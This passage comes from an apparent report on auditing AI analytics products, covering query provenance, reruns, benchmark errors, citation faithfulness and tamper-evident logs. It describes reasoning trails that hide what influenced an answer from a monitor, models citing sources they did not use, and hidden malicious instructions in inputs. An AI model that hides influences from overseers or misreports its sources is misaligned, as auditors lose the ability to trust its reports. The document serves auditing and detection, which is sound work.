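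Anwar and colleagues also report gains for models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. But the method does not ensure complete reasoning. A one-sided case for the weather would make the answer "weather" more likely and could earn a high reward without mentioning the analysts' instruction. A monitor could predict the conclusion from such a text without detecting what had prompted that conclusion.

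### Questions that need no written steps

A current model can answer many analytics questions without writing out its reasoning. To answer "What was northern revenue last quarter?", the model has to pick a table, write a short query and report the result. As with Lanham and colleagues' easy science questions, any reasoning in the trail is weak evidence of how the model decided, and a lack of reasoning is no cause for suspicion. The choice between gross and net revenue could change the answer substantially and never appear in the reasoning.

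The model has to write the query to get the figures, so a reader can see from the SQL whether the total includes returned goods, even if the reasoning is empty.

The director's question about the fall in revenue takes more work and produces a longer trail, but some of its steps are just as easy. Once the database has returned the comparison of wet and dry weeks, the model needs only one short inference to conclude that the weather was responsible, which is trivial compared with a 40-minute mathematics problem. The analysts' instruction could most easily change the answer at this step. An auditor most wants to find that influence, but the model has little need to write it down because the inference is so easy.

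The retailer could accept the monitorability tax and use a smaller model that reasons at greater length. That would probably give the auditor more to read, but on a step this easy even a small model may write reasoning it doesn't need to reach the answer. Rerunning the product without the instruction would be a better test.

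## What the log of queries and calculations proves

The trail for the director's question contains both the model's statement that spending fell only in wet weeks and the SQL that joined A's spending figures to C's rainfall records, with the rows the database returned. The SQL is better evidence because the database calculated the 14% fall by executing it, whereas the model's statement may have had no effect on the answer. A sceptic can also rerun the SQL, and cryptographic methods can let an outsider confirm a result without seeing the data.

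### What an exact rerun needs

A rerun is guaranteed to return the same number only if nothing that affects the result has changed. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies with databases, policy memos and a hidden record of every event that changed the data. One question about a coffee chain is how many members of its loyalty scheme were in the Bronze tier on 21 August 2026. The answer is 826. Five days later the company moved members between tiers and overwrote the old values, so a count on the current table gives 880.

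To make an exact rerun possible, the retailer would have to keep more than the query.

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A snapshot of the data | Later corrections change the total |
| The SQL, with the views and functions it calls | Someone may have edited a stored definition of revenue |
| Fixed dates, time zone and random seed | "Last quarter" means a different quarter in July |
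| The permissions of the person who asked | Row filters hide different rows from different people |

Databricks applies each user's own permissions, so an auditor with wider access than the director could run the same SQL and get a larger total, with no error message to explain the difference.

Some companies store a hash of the data, which is a short code calculated from its contents. A hash can confirm that a copy is the right one but cannot recreate a lost copy. PromptQL, which sells AI analytics software, therefore advises firms that log a hash to keep a snapshot of the data as well. Even with the snapshot, rerunning a query can give a slightly different result. For example, a query for the ten best-selling products may return a different tenth product if two are tied for tenth place and the SQL has no rule for ties.

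Asking the question again is a different test from rerunning the query, because the model may write different SQL. Snowflake's *Reference* recommends a setting that automatically selects the best available model and switches as new ones appear. A different answer might therefore reflect a new model, new data or ordinary variation.

### Which rows a result came from

Database researchers have precise terms for how a result depends on its source rows. *Why and Where* (2001) introduced the distinction between why-provenance and where-provenance, and *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) surveys both and a third kind, how-provenance.

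Suppose the retailer's product had pooled the spending figures from A and B, joined them to C's rainfall records, and listed each wet week once with its change in spending. For the third week of the quarter, the three tables contain these rows:

| Row | Provider | Week | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | A | 3 | Spending down 14% |
| x2 | B | 3 | Spending down 14% |
| y1 | C | 3 | Wet |

The query returns one row for this week: "3, down 14%".

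Why-provenance gives the smallest sets of rows that are enough to produce a result, which here are {x1, y1} and {x2, y1}. Where-provenance gives the cells from which the query copied a value. The 14% figure came from the spending cells in x1 and x2, so its where-provenance omits C's row, y1, although the result would disappear without that row.

How-provenance records how the rows combined. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, in *Provenance Semirings* (2007), write it as a polynomial, in which multiplication joins rows that the query used together and addition separates alternatives:

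x1·y1 + x2·y1

In words, the query could produce the result from A's row and C's row, or from B's row and C's row. The expression also equals (x1 + x2)·y1, which means that the result needs C's row and at least one of A's and B's rows.

A reader can use the polynomial to test the effect of removing a row by setting that row to 0 and the others to 1. Without A's row, the expression is 0·1 + 1·1 = 1, so the query still returns the result. Without C's row, it is 1·0 + 1·0 = 0, so the result disappears. With every row present, it equals 2, the number of copies the query would have returned if it had kept duplicates.

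How-provenance contains more detail than why-provenance. *Principles of scalable data management*, a set of lecture slides by Gatterbauer, gives the example of a result whose how-provenance is 2r² + rs. Two of its three derivations use row r twice, and the third uses rows r and s once each. Its why-provenance is just {r}, because r is enough on its own to produce the result. Existing software can compute both forms. Documentation on PGXN, a site that distributes PostgreSQL database extensions, describes one function that returns the minimal sets for why-provenance and another that returns the polynomial for how-provenance.

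The £10.8m for northern revenue is the sum of the amounts in every northern row for the quarter. The database did not copy it from any cell, so the figure has no where-provenance in this strict sense. To trace a total, a system has to keep each row's amount with its label.

The query in the director's trail joined only A's table to C's, so its how-provenance for week 3 is x1·y1, which doesn't include B's row. Provenance describes only the query that ran, not other queries that would have given the same result. This affects payment because a method such as the Shapley value would divide credit differently depending on which of the two polynomials it started from.

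### The cost of tracking rows

Recording provenance for every row takes a lot of resources when data arrive continuously. In *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows*, Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate that a system processing a million events a second would create 3.6 billion provenance records an hour at the first stage alone. They propose storing only how much data passed between stages in each time window. In their example, three entries replace the links to 2,000 separate rows. An auditor could use those entries to work out how much each source contributed, but could no longer find the individual rows.

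Tracking provenance is much less of a burden for a product that answers a few hundred questions a day. Gatterbauer's slides give an overhead of about 30% for one database system that tracked it. The retailer could also calculate the provenance only after someone disputed an answer, provided it had kept the snapshot.

### When a language model filters or labels the rows

Some databases now let a query call a language model. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) extends an established benchmark to this kind of SQL. The retailer might use such a function to count customer comments that blame the weather for a cancelled purchase. If the model labels 120 of 400 comments this way, the database can count them exactly and record which comments they were. But the total is only as reliable as the labels, and no written rule explains why a comment received one.

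Ordinary code can also mislabel rows, but a reader can find the fault. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched medical records for the text "MALE" and also matched "FEMALE". Anyone who read the code could see the mistake and predict which patients it affected. When a language model labels the rows, the log should contain the prompt, the model version and the label for each row. Reusing the stored labels would reproduce the count of 120, but checking whether 120 is right would require reading a sample of the comments, including some of the 280 that the model rejected.

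### A graph of the whole run

The survey by Wang and colleagues extends provenance from a single query to everything an agent does. Its execution-provenance graph has two kinds of node. Evidence units are things with content, such as a document, a table of results or a claim. Execution units are events, such as a tool call. Nine types of link connect them, in four groups:

| Group | Links | How someone establishes them |
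|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Use, generate, update | Mostly by reading the software's log |
| Derivation | Derive | By checking that one content is a transformation of another |
| Causal dependence | Trigger, depend on | Usually by removing something and running the agent again |
| Meaning | Support, contradict, invalidate | By comparing what the two contents state |

In the retailer's graph, the query joining A's and C's figures is an execution unit. It used those figures to generate a table of results, which supports the claim that spending fell in wet weeks. The product also fetched B's figures before it ran the query, but the order of events alone does not create a link, and no later step used B's figures.

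Wang and colleagues also define a narrower view, called evidence tracing, which keeps the links for meaning and derivation and drops the procedural and causal ones. The view adds a "candidate" link to mark a possible contribution when content flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has judged whether the source supports the claim. Many runs can produce the same narrow view, so an auditor cannot reconstruct the run from it.

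The two views would lead an auditor to different conclusions about the retailer's case. B's figures match A's, so a reviewer could correctly link them to the claim that spending fell, and the evidence view would then include a source that the product never used. If reruns showed that the analysts' instruction about the weather had influenced the answer, the full graph would include that influence, but the evidence view would omit it because the instruction doesn't support any claim. A product that displays only supporting evidence may therefore hide the influence an auditor most needs to see.

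### What an agent can reach and what it read

In September, Snowflake's *Data lineage for Cortex Agents* (2026) announced a lineage feature that shows which data an agent can reach through the tools in its specification. An administrator can follow the path from a table, through a semantic view (a layer of business definitions over the tables), to the agent. Snowflake records the path when someone creates the agent or commits a new version, so an agent created before the feature doesn't appear in the lineage graph until someone commits a new version of it.

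The lineage graph shows which data each agent can reach, so if C corrected its rainfall records, the retailer could find every agent that might have relied on them. But the graph would look the same whether or not an agent had ever answered a question. For the director's question, B's table would appear in the graph and in the retrieval log, but not in the SQL behind the answer. Anyone who used the graph to decide whose data had mattered would credit all three providers for every question, including questions that needed only the firm's own sales table.

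### A query that runs correctly and answers the wrong question

Suppose the director meant revenue after returns, but the retailer's revenue column holds sales before returns. The product's query added up that column when it should also have subtracted the returned goods.

| Northern region | Same quarter a year earlier | Last quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | £12.0m | £10.8m | −10% |
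| Returned goods | £1.6m | £0.7m | −56% |
| Net revenue | £10.4m | £10.1m | −3% |

Most of the fall in gross revenue does not exist under the director's definition of revenue. Yet the query ran without error, a rerun would give the same total to the penny, and the provenance would list the right rows for gross revenue. The log shows that the product calculated gross revenue, but it cannot show whether the director wanted that total.

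Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *ESQ-Bench*, call a query that runs but has the wrong meaning a silent semantic divergence. Some cases depend on details that even someone who reads SQL might miss. For example, a query for products with no returns could select those `NOT IN` the list of returned products. If one entry in that list has a blank product code, SQL cannot rule out that the blank matches any given product, so the query returns nothing. The analytics product might then report that customers had returned every item in the range.

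The definition a query depends on may not be in the database. In SynthCorp's simulated companies, one kind of event produces a memo that excludes staff-discounted sales from revenue. An agent that reads only the tables will include those sales, and its SQL will still look reasonable.

### How often generated queries are right

Models have become much better at writing SQL. On the leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, a benchmark based on business databases, an early agent using o1-preview scored 23.58% on the Snowflake questions. The leading system had reached 90.31% by May 2026. In June, *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reported 94.15%, or 515 of 547 questions. *LuthorSQL* (2026) tested Claude Opus on new questions about public data, nearly all dated July 2026 or later. The model answered 92.1% correctly, although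 the questions often named the columns or codes to use.

*GROUND* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks do not test separately for a firm's approved metrics, required filters or level of reporting. SynthCorp comes closer, because 80% of its 256 questions need evidence from documents or the data catalogue as well as SQL. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 54.6% correctly when given only the database's structure. When it could search the documents, it reached 86.6–88.8%, depending on the tools. Many of the remaining failures were differences in format, and accepting those answers raised the higher figure to 94%.

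One of the remaining errors was in Opus's answers to the loyalty-scheme question, which required several totals. In all 12 runs, Opus got the number of Bronze members wrong and every other total right. It counted 880 each time, without checking whether anyone had changed tier since the date in the question. Because the wrong figure was the same in every run, repeating the question would have made it look more reliable.

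Ma and colleagues set a harder test of 104 questions. Each needs data from at least two databases, often with mismatched identifiers or with values buried in text. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly on the first attempt, and newer models may do better. An automated judge attributed about 90% of the wrong answers to a bad plan or a faulty calculation and 11% to the wrong choice of data. A human reviewer fully agreed with the judge in 20 of 30 cases. A trail that lists only the tables behind an answer would look right for most of these mistakes, so the reader has to check the calculation.

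### Errors in the benchmarks' own answers

A benchmark marks a query as correct if its result matches that of a reference query, which is usually written by a person. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found problems in 52.8% of the 498 questions they checked in BIRD, a widely used benchmark. In Spider 2.0-Snow, they found problems in 76 of the 121 questions with published reference queries (62.8%). They used that benchmark's answers as of August 2025, which its team has since revised.

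Some of the questions were ambiguous, and some reference queries ran without error but did not answer the question. Several ended a date range at the first moment of its last day, so they missed almost everything that happened that day. A similar query would drop the final day of sales from the retailer's quarter. Another reference query counted kindergarten pupils when the question was about grades 1 to 12.

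These errors affect which system looks best. Jin and colleagues took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed it, and retested 16 systems. One system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, and others moved by as many as nine places. Part of a high score on the uncorrected questions can come from matching the annotators' mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues used their record of simulated events to catch such errors. The first version of their reference query for the loyalty-scheme question also gave 880, and without that record the benchmark would have marked Opus's wrong answer as correct. A real company rarely has such a complete history of its data.

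### Approved queries and fixed compilers

A firm can reduce these errors by defining its terms in advance, for example by storing verified queries, which are the basis of Genie's trusted label. The firm can then be confident that "net revenue" subtracts returns as its accountants intended, but not that the product has picked the right query or filled in the right region and dates. According to Snowflake's reference page, a question very similar to a verified query goes to a faster model that specialises in SQL and skips extended reasoning. An auditor should therefore compare the SQL that ran with the approved version before relying on the flag.

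Another approach limits the model to planning. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent* describes a layer of curated definitions between the model and each database. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a model that produces a restricted plan, which fixed code turns into SQL. For the director, the plan might be "metric: gross revenue; region: north; compare with: same quarter a year earlier".

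Fixed code always turns the same plan into the same SQL for a given version of the definitions, and the model cannot invent its own formula for revenue. The plan is also short enough for a director who doesn't read SQL to notice the word "gross". But the model can still choose the wrong metric, and the product cannot answer questions that the definitions don't cover. Results also depend on how well someone has prepared the layer. The agent that scored 94.15% overall got only 10 of 18 questions right on databases built for Snowflake, though 18 questions are too few for a precise estimate. The agent's developers attribute the remaining failures mainly to SQL dialects and to how complete each layer was.

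Databricks' Inspect feature checks a query after it has been generated. It writes smaller queries to test the original's filters, date ranges and joins, then corrects any problems it finds. This could catch the missing last day of a quarter, but it would probably not catch the confusion between gross and net revenue if the model had misinterpreted the question.

### From a query result to a cause

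A query log can show that an agent never investigated the explanation it gave. *DataTrace* plants faults in data systems and asks agents to find them. In one case, daily revenue reads $124 million when it should be $127 million, because a table is supplying the previous day's exchange rates. One agent opens the exchange rates and payments and traces the error forward. Another reads only the revenue figure and a log, then guesses the same cause. Both are right, but their query logs show that only the first had grounds for its answer. On average, seven commercial models found the planted cause in 48% of cases, and in 18% of their correct diagnoses they had inspected less than half of the relevant evidence.

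An explanation for a fall in sales is harder to check, because the true cause isn't known in advance. Ma and colleagues left out questions such as "why are my sales going down?" because they have no single stable answer to mark against. Simulation partly solves this problem. Zhang and colleagues can build an effect of weather on sales into a simulated company, so researchers know what an agent should find.

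The retailer has no such answer key. To confirm the product's causal claim, it would need to know what customers would have spent if the eight wet weeks had been dry, and no table records that. More queries could still make the claim more or less believable. For example, revenue in the other regions was level, so if C's records show those regions were just as wet, the weather becomes a weaker explanation.

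The director could also compare the fall in the retailer's garden sales with the fall across the region. A's figures show that spending on garden goods fell about 9% across the northern region. Suppose the retailer's garden sales were £4.0m a year earlier. A 9% fall would have cost it £0.36m, but its garden sales fell by £0.9m. The weather might explain the first £0.36m, which is less than a third of the £1.2m fall in gross revenue. The other £0.54m of lost garden sales would need another explanation, and a new competitor would be an obvious one to investigate.

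## Whether cited documents support the answer and were used to produce it

Rerunning a database query can recalculate the 14% fall in spending, but it can't check sentences based on documents. Suppose the retailer's product also searches a library of trade magazines and finds an article stating that rain usually reduces sales of garden goods. The answer repeats this claim and links to the article. The director can open the link, but the link alone doesn't show that the article supports the claim or that the model relied on it.

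### How a product attaches citations

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from retrieved documents, the simplest way to add citations is to number the documents and instruct the model to put the right number after each sentence as it writes. Alternatively, the model writes without citations, and a separate program then matches each sentence to a document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that citations added afterwards cannot reflect how the model produced the answer, because the program chooses them after the model has finished. A model that cites as it writes may be citing the documents it used, but this is not guaranteed.

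Some models write cited answers in stages. Cohere's Command R+, which Wallat and colleagues tested, first predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite. It then writes an answer without citations, then one with them.

A product can also check an answer before the user sees it. The market research firm IDC describes such a check in *What Is Data Provenance in AI Research?*, a page about its product IDC Quanta. IDC says that one agent retrieves its reports and another queries its datasets. A third, the Composer, combines the results into an answer and checks that every claim is grounded in the retrieved material and not in "what the model already knows from training".

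Such a check cannot fully support that last part. Comparing a claim with a retrieved report can show that the two agree, but they would also agree if the model had already known the fact and never used the report. The Composer also checks its own answer, and IDC's description gives no error rate.

### Retrieved, supporting and used

The retrieval log can show that the trade article was in the model's input. A reader has to compare the article with the answer to judge whether the article supports it, and only an experiment can test whether the model used the article to produce the answer.

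Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced the statement. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and has two documents in its input, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model produced the answer from its training, it might cite the first document because the content matches the answer, which would be correct but unfaithful. It might also cite the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, which would be incorrect. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for answering first and finding a source later.

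A director who only wants to know whether rain reduces garden sales may not care how the model came to cite the article, because the article is evidence either way. But a model that reaches a conclusion first may cite only the documents that support it. Whether the model used the article also matters to anyone who wants to pay the magazine for its contribution.

### Precision and recall for a four-sentence answer

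Two measures describe how well citations support an answer:

citation precision = correct citations / all citations

citation recall = sentences supported by their own citations / all sentences that make a claim

Suppose the product gives the director a longer answer with four citations.

| Sentence | Cited sources | Correct citations | Supported by its citations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern revenue fell 10% from a year earlier. | Sales table | 1 of 1 | Yes |
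| Garden and outdoor goods made up £0.9m of the £1.2m fall. | None | – | No |
| Across the region, spending on garden goods fell only in wet weeks. | A, C | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| The wet weather caused the retailer's lost sales. | Trade article | 0 of 1 | No |

Precision is 3/4, or 75%, and recall is 2/4, or 50%. The second sentence is true, and the sales table would support it, but it counts against recall because it has no citation for the reader to check. The article describes what rain usually does, which is not enough to support the fourth sentence's claim about this retailer and quarter. If the product had cited only the sales table, for the first sentence, precision would have been 100% and recall 25%.

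The third sentence needs data from both A and C, since A has no rainfall figures and C has no spending figures. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI research tools, used a language model to judge each statement against one source at a time. Such a judge should reject both citations, and precision and recall would each drop to 25%. An analytics product can avoid this problem by citing the result of the query that joined the two tables.

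### Support in deployed products

The best-known audits cover tools that search the web, not products that query a company's data. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes tests that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran in February 2025. Researchers gave each of eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles, for 1,600 queries in all, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

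This test asked tools to find a known article, so it did not measure whether citations support the claims in an ordinary answer. The researchers also ran each query only once. But some of the errors are relevant to how data sources get credit. Several tools cited copies of an article on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original, even when the publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company. The retailer's product could likewise cite a reseller of C's rainfall records and leave C out.

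In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study closer to ordinary use. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. The full report by the EBU and BBC gives a rate of 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* notes that the study used free consumer versions, so paid products may do better. A Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026).

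Research agents, which search many sources and write a long report, produce far more citations. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine search and research tools in August 2025. Citation accuracy, which is the same as precision, ranged from 31% for GPT-5 with web search to 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode. In that mode, 12.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source, compared with 97.5% in Perplexity's deep research mode. You.com's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left two-thirds of them uncited, so a long source list is a poor sign of careful work.

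These figures are approximate. The judge's decisions correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators on 100 checks, and the paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile, because 58% of its citations were accurate but almost none of its relevant statements had support. Many of the accurate citations may have been for statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

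Citation quality varies widely in other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked separately whether each cited link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it agreed with the claim. When agents searched more deeply, factual accuracy fell while link validity and relevance stayed stable, so a product that checks only whether its links work would miss the decline.

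*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors through three open-source multi-agent research systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that coordinates the others, and most of those errors involved citations. A product with a similar design should therefore check the finished answer as well as the notes it draws on.

### Tests on financial questions

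Financial tests are closer to the retailer's case, but some do not check sources. The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) asked models to provide sources but did not evaluate them. *FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to financial questions, treats citations alone as insufficient and also evaluates the numerical reasoning, because a financial answer often depends on a calculation. For example, a citation to the sales table supports the figures of £12.0m and £10.8m, but a reader still has to check that the difference is 10%.

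*Show Your Work* (2026) uses a stricter test. It asks a model for particular figures from 90 recent filings by 45 large US companies, such as the value of an item for a named company and period. The model receives the page with the answer, a neighbouring page and a random page, and must return a word-for-word quotation with its answer. Software grades the answer against the machine-readable tags that companies put in their filings.

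The test also counts "confident-wrong" answers, which give a wrong value but pass every check. This can happen when a model accurately quotes the wrong figure, such as last year's revenue from a table that also contains this year's, because the quotation still matches the filing.

A correctly quoted source can still be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that traces a claim to its citation and source passage and also checks whether the source is reliable. If C's rain gauge was faulty, the conclusion in the director's answer could be wrong even if every citation was correct.

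### Citations added after the fact

To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+ answer questions using five Wikipedia passages. They then added a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage it had not cited for that phrase, and ran the question again. The added phrase gave the model no new information, so a model that cites what it used should not have changed its citation.

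In the reruns where the phrase reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compares each result with a run without the added phrase. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words of this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. The added words moved 9–15% of citations on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages and 3% on questions about other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding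 correct answers did no better.

A raw count can be badly misleading without the comparison runs. When Khan and Bhuyan added words to passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79–90% of the model's new answers cited those passages somewhere. Without the added words, 100% did.

A moved citation is evidence that the model chooses citations partly by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read the Ledger article, used it, and then cited the wrong passage.

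Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the source of the answer more directly. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false version, it had relied on the passages, and if it gave the original, it had relied on memory. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

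The rate depends on how implausible the false date is. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by 2–5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120–200 years. The model may have read the passage in both cases and rejected the more absurd date, so the test partly measures how readily a model overrules its sources. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest model reported the altered date but objected that the source seemed wrong.

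Abbas and colleagues also used a standard program for checking support to try to identify which claims came from a model's memory, but it did no better than chance. They argue that support checks are bound to fail here, because a model that answers from memory cites a source that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect failure with ordinary documents, but it does not explain the failure in their experiment, where the altered passages contradicted the claims. For one model, the cited passage contained the claimed date for none of the 35 claims from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. A simple search for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the program was also poor at detecting wrong numbers. This is a serious weakness for analytics products because their answers are full of numbers.

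A model almost certainly learned the idea that rain hurts garden sales during training, though it is unlikely to have learned the retailer's own revenue. The analysts could change the trade article to say that rain increases sales and run the product again. If the answer still said that rain hurts sales and cited the article, the product would have cited the article without using it.

### Removing sources and measuring the effect

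Changing one fact tests one source. To score every source at once, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many different combinations of sources from the model's input, a technique known as context ablation. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input into sources, which can be documents, tables or single sentences.
2. Remove each source with a probability of one half, and calculate the probability p that the model would still write the same statement. Repeat this with other random selections.
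3. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. Each source's weight is its attribution score.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets many weights to zero, on the assumption that a statement usually depends on only a few sources. This keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

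Any method that removes one source at a time can miss the effect of duplicate sources. Suppose the model reads the records from A, B and C as text and writes that spending fell only in wet weeks. It writes this statement with probability 0.9 if the input includes C and at least one of A and B, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

| Sources present | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 | 2.2 |
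| B and C | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| A and B | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| C only | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Removing A or B alone changes nothing, because the other holds the same figures, so each scores 0, while C scores 4.4.

ContextCite does better here because its random selections sometimes remove A and B together. If all eight combinations appear equally often, the scores without LASSO's adjustment are 1.1 for A, 1.1 for B and 3.3 for C. The linear model is still wrong about some combinations. With only C present, it predicts a probability of 50%, when the true figure is 10%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to have difficulty when many sources contain the same information. With ten copies of the spending figures, only one random selection in 1,024 would remove them all, so 32 runs would probably not show that the statement depended on them.

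The model's memory can also duplicate a document. If the model can produce the claim that rain hurts garden sales without the trade article, removing the article changes little, and the article gets a low score although it supports the sentence. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, removing one passage at a time only weakly distinguished claims that came from memory from claims that relied on the passages. Removing every passage and measuring the change in the probability of the disputed date worked better. They still considered this measure too inaccurate to act on, because it shows what the model's memory contains rather than whether the model used it for the answer.

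Testing which sources an analytics agent used takes more care than testing a model that reads a few documents. Once the query has joined A's figures to C's, the result is in the model's input, and removing A's original table would leave the same information in place. The analysts would have to remove A before the retrieval step and rerun the whole product. A similar problem arises within an answer. After the model has written that spending fell only in wet weeks, it can infer the role of the weather from that sentence, so the sources behind that sentence may score near zero for the conclusion.

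The method can also detect influences that nobody would cite. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite ranked malicious instructions hidden in the input as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The retailer's analysts could also score their standing instruction about the weather as a source.

### Checks for every answer

The cost of a check depends mainly on how many extra times a model has to run.

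| Check | What it can establish | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each citation in the retrieval log | The product retrieved the source | Almost none |
| Search the source for the quoted words or figures | The source contains them | Almost none |
| Have a second model compare each sentence with all its citations | The sources support the sentence | One short model call per sentence |
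| Compare every sentence with every source | Which supporting sources the answer left out | About 30 calls per answer in the DeepTRACE audit |
| Change a fact in a source and rerun | The answer depends on that fact | One more run of the product |
| ContextCite | How much each source influenced a statement | About 32 times the cost of the original answer |

A product could run the first three checks on every answer. The director's four sentences would require three short model calls, since the sentence without a citation needs only a warning. The second model should receive the query results as well as the documents, and ordinary code should compare the numbers.

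The first check works only if the product keeps a full retrieval log. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such logs, does not record the retrieved documents or the search text unless someone turns those fields on, according to *Data Lineage Tools for AI Systems*, a blog post by Future AGI, which sells monitoring software.

Testing whether an answer used its cited documents is too expensive to do routinely. ContextCite can do its runs in parallel, and one set covers every sentence in an answer, but a firm that asks 300 questions a day would pay for 9,600 extra runs. The method also needs the probability that the model assigns to a given text, which the supplier of a closed model may not provide. The retailer could reserve the method for disputed answers and a small random sample. Testing three answers a day would take 96 runs, or more if the analysts have to repeat the retrieval and queries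 each time.

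## How records are protected from alteration and what the law requires

Checking queries and citations is of little use if someone has changed the record since the run. Someone who ignored the model's note that a competitor might have caused the fall in northern revenue has a reason to delete that note if it turns out to be right.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A tamper-evident log usually links its entries in a hash chain. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's content and the hash before it:

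hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the hash function. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256. In this simplified example, H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash if someone changes 14 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern revenue, in units of £100,000 | 108 | 11 | 11 |
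| Fall in spending in wet weeks, % | 14 | 91 | 81 |
| Fall in revenue given in the answer, % | 10 | 65 | 92 |

The second hash is 7 × 11 + 14 = 91. The third is 65, the remainder of 7 × 91 + 10 = 647.

If someone changes the 14 to 4 and leaves the hashes alone, a reader who recalculates the second hash gets 81 where the log has 91. If they also replace the 91 with 81, the third entry stops matching, because its hash should now be 92. Hiding one edit therefore requires recalculating every hash from that entry onward. With this toy function, changing 14 to 111 would leave all the hashes the same, but nobody knows a practical way to change an entry without changing its SHA-256 hash.

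However, the rewritten chain of 11, 81 and 92 is internally consistent. Anyone who controls the whole log can produce such a chain, or can delete the last few entries and leave a shorter one that still passes the check. To detect either change, a reader needs something that person doesn't control.

One option is to sign the latest hash with a private key, which lets anyone with the matching public key check the digital signature. An intruder who lacks the private key can't sign an altered chain, but the company that holds the key still can.

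An outside timestamp can also help reveal changes made by the company itself. The company sends its latest hash to an independent service, which signs the hash and the time without receiving the entries. The company can't then obtain a March timestamp for a chain it rewrote in June. It can also publish checkpoints by giving customers or auditors the latest hash and the number of entries. Anyone who kept a checkpoint would notice if the log no longer matched it. Recipients need to compare their copies, because a dishonest company could show each of them a different chain. The company can also change new entries undetected before the next checkpoint. If it publishes a hash at midnight, for example, it can still rewrite that afternoon's entries at 6 p.m.

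### Proving that a query ran correctly

A hash chain can protect a stored figure but can't show that the database calculated it correctly. An auditor could rerun the query, but only with access to the retailer's data. Proof of SQL, software from the data company Space and Time, lets an outsider check a result without that access.

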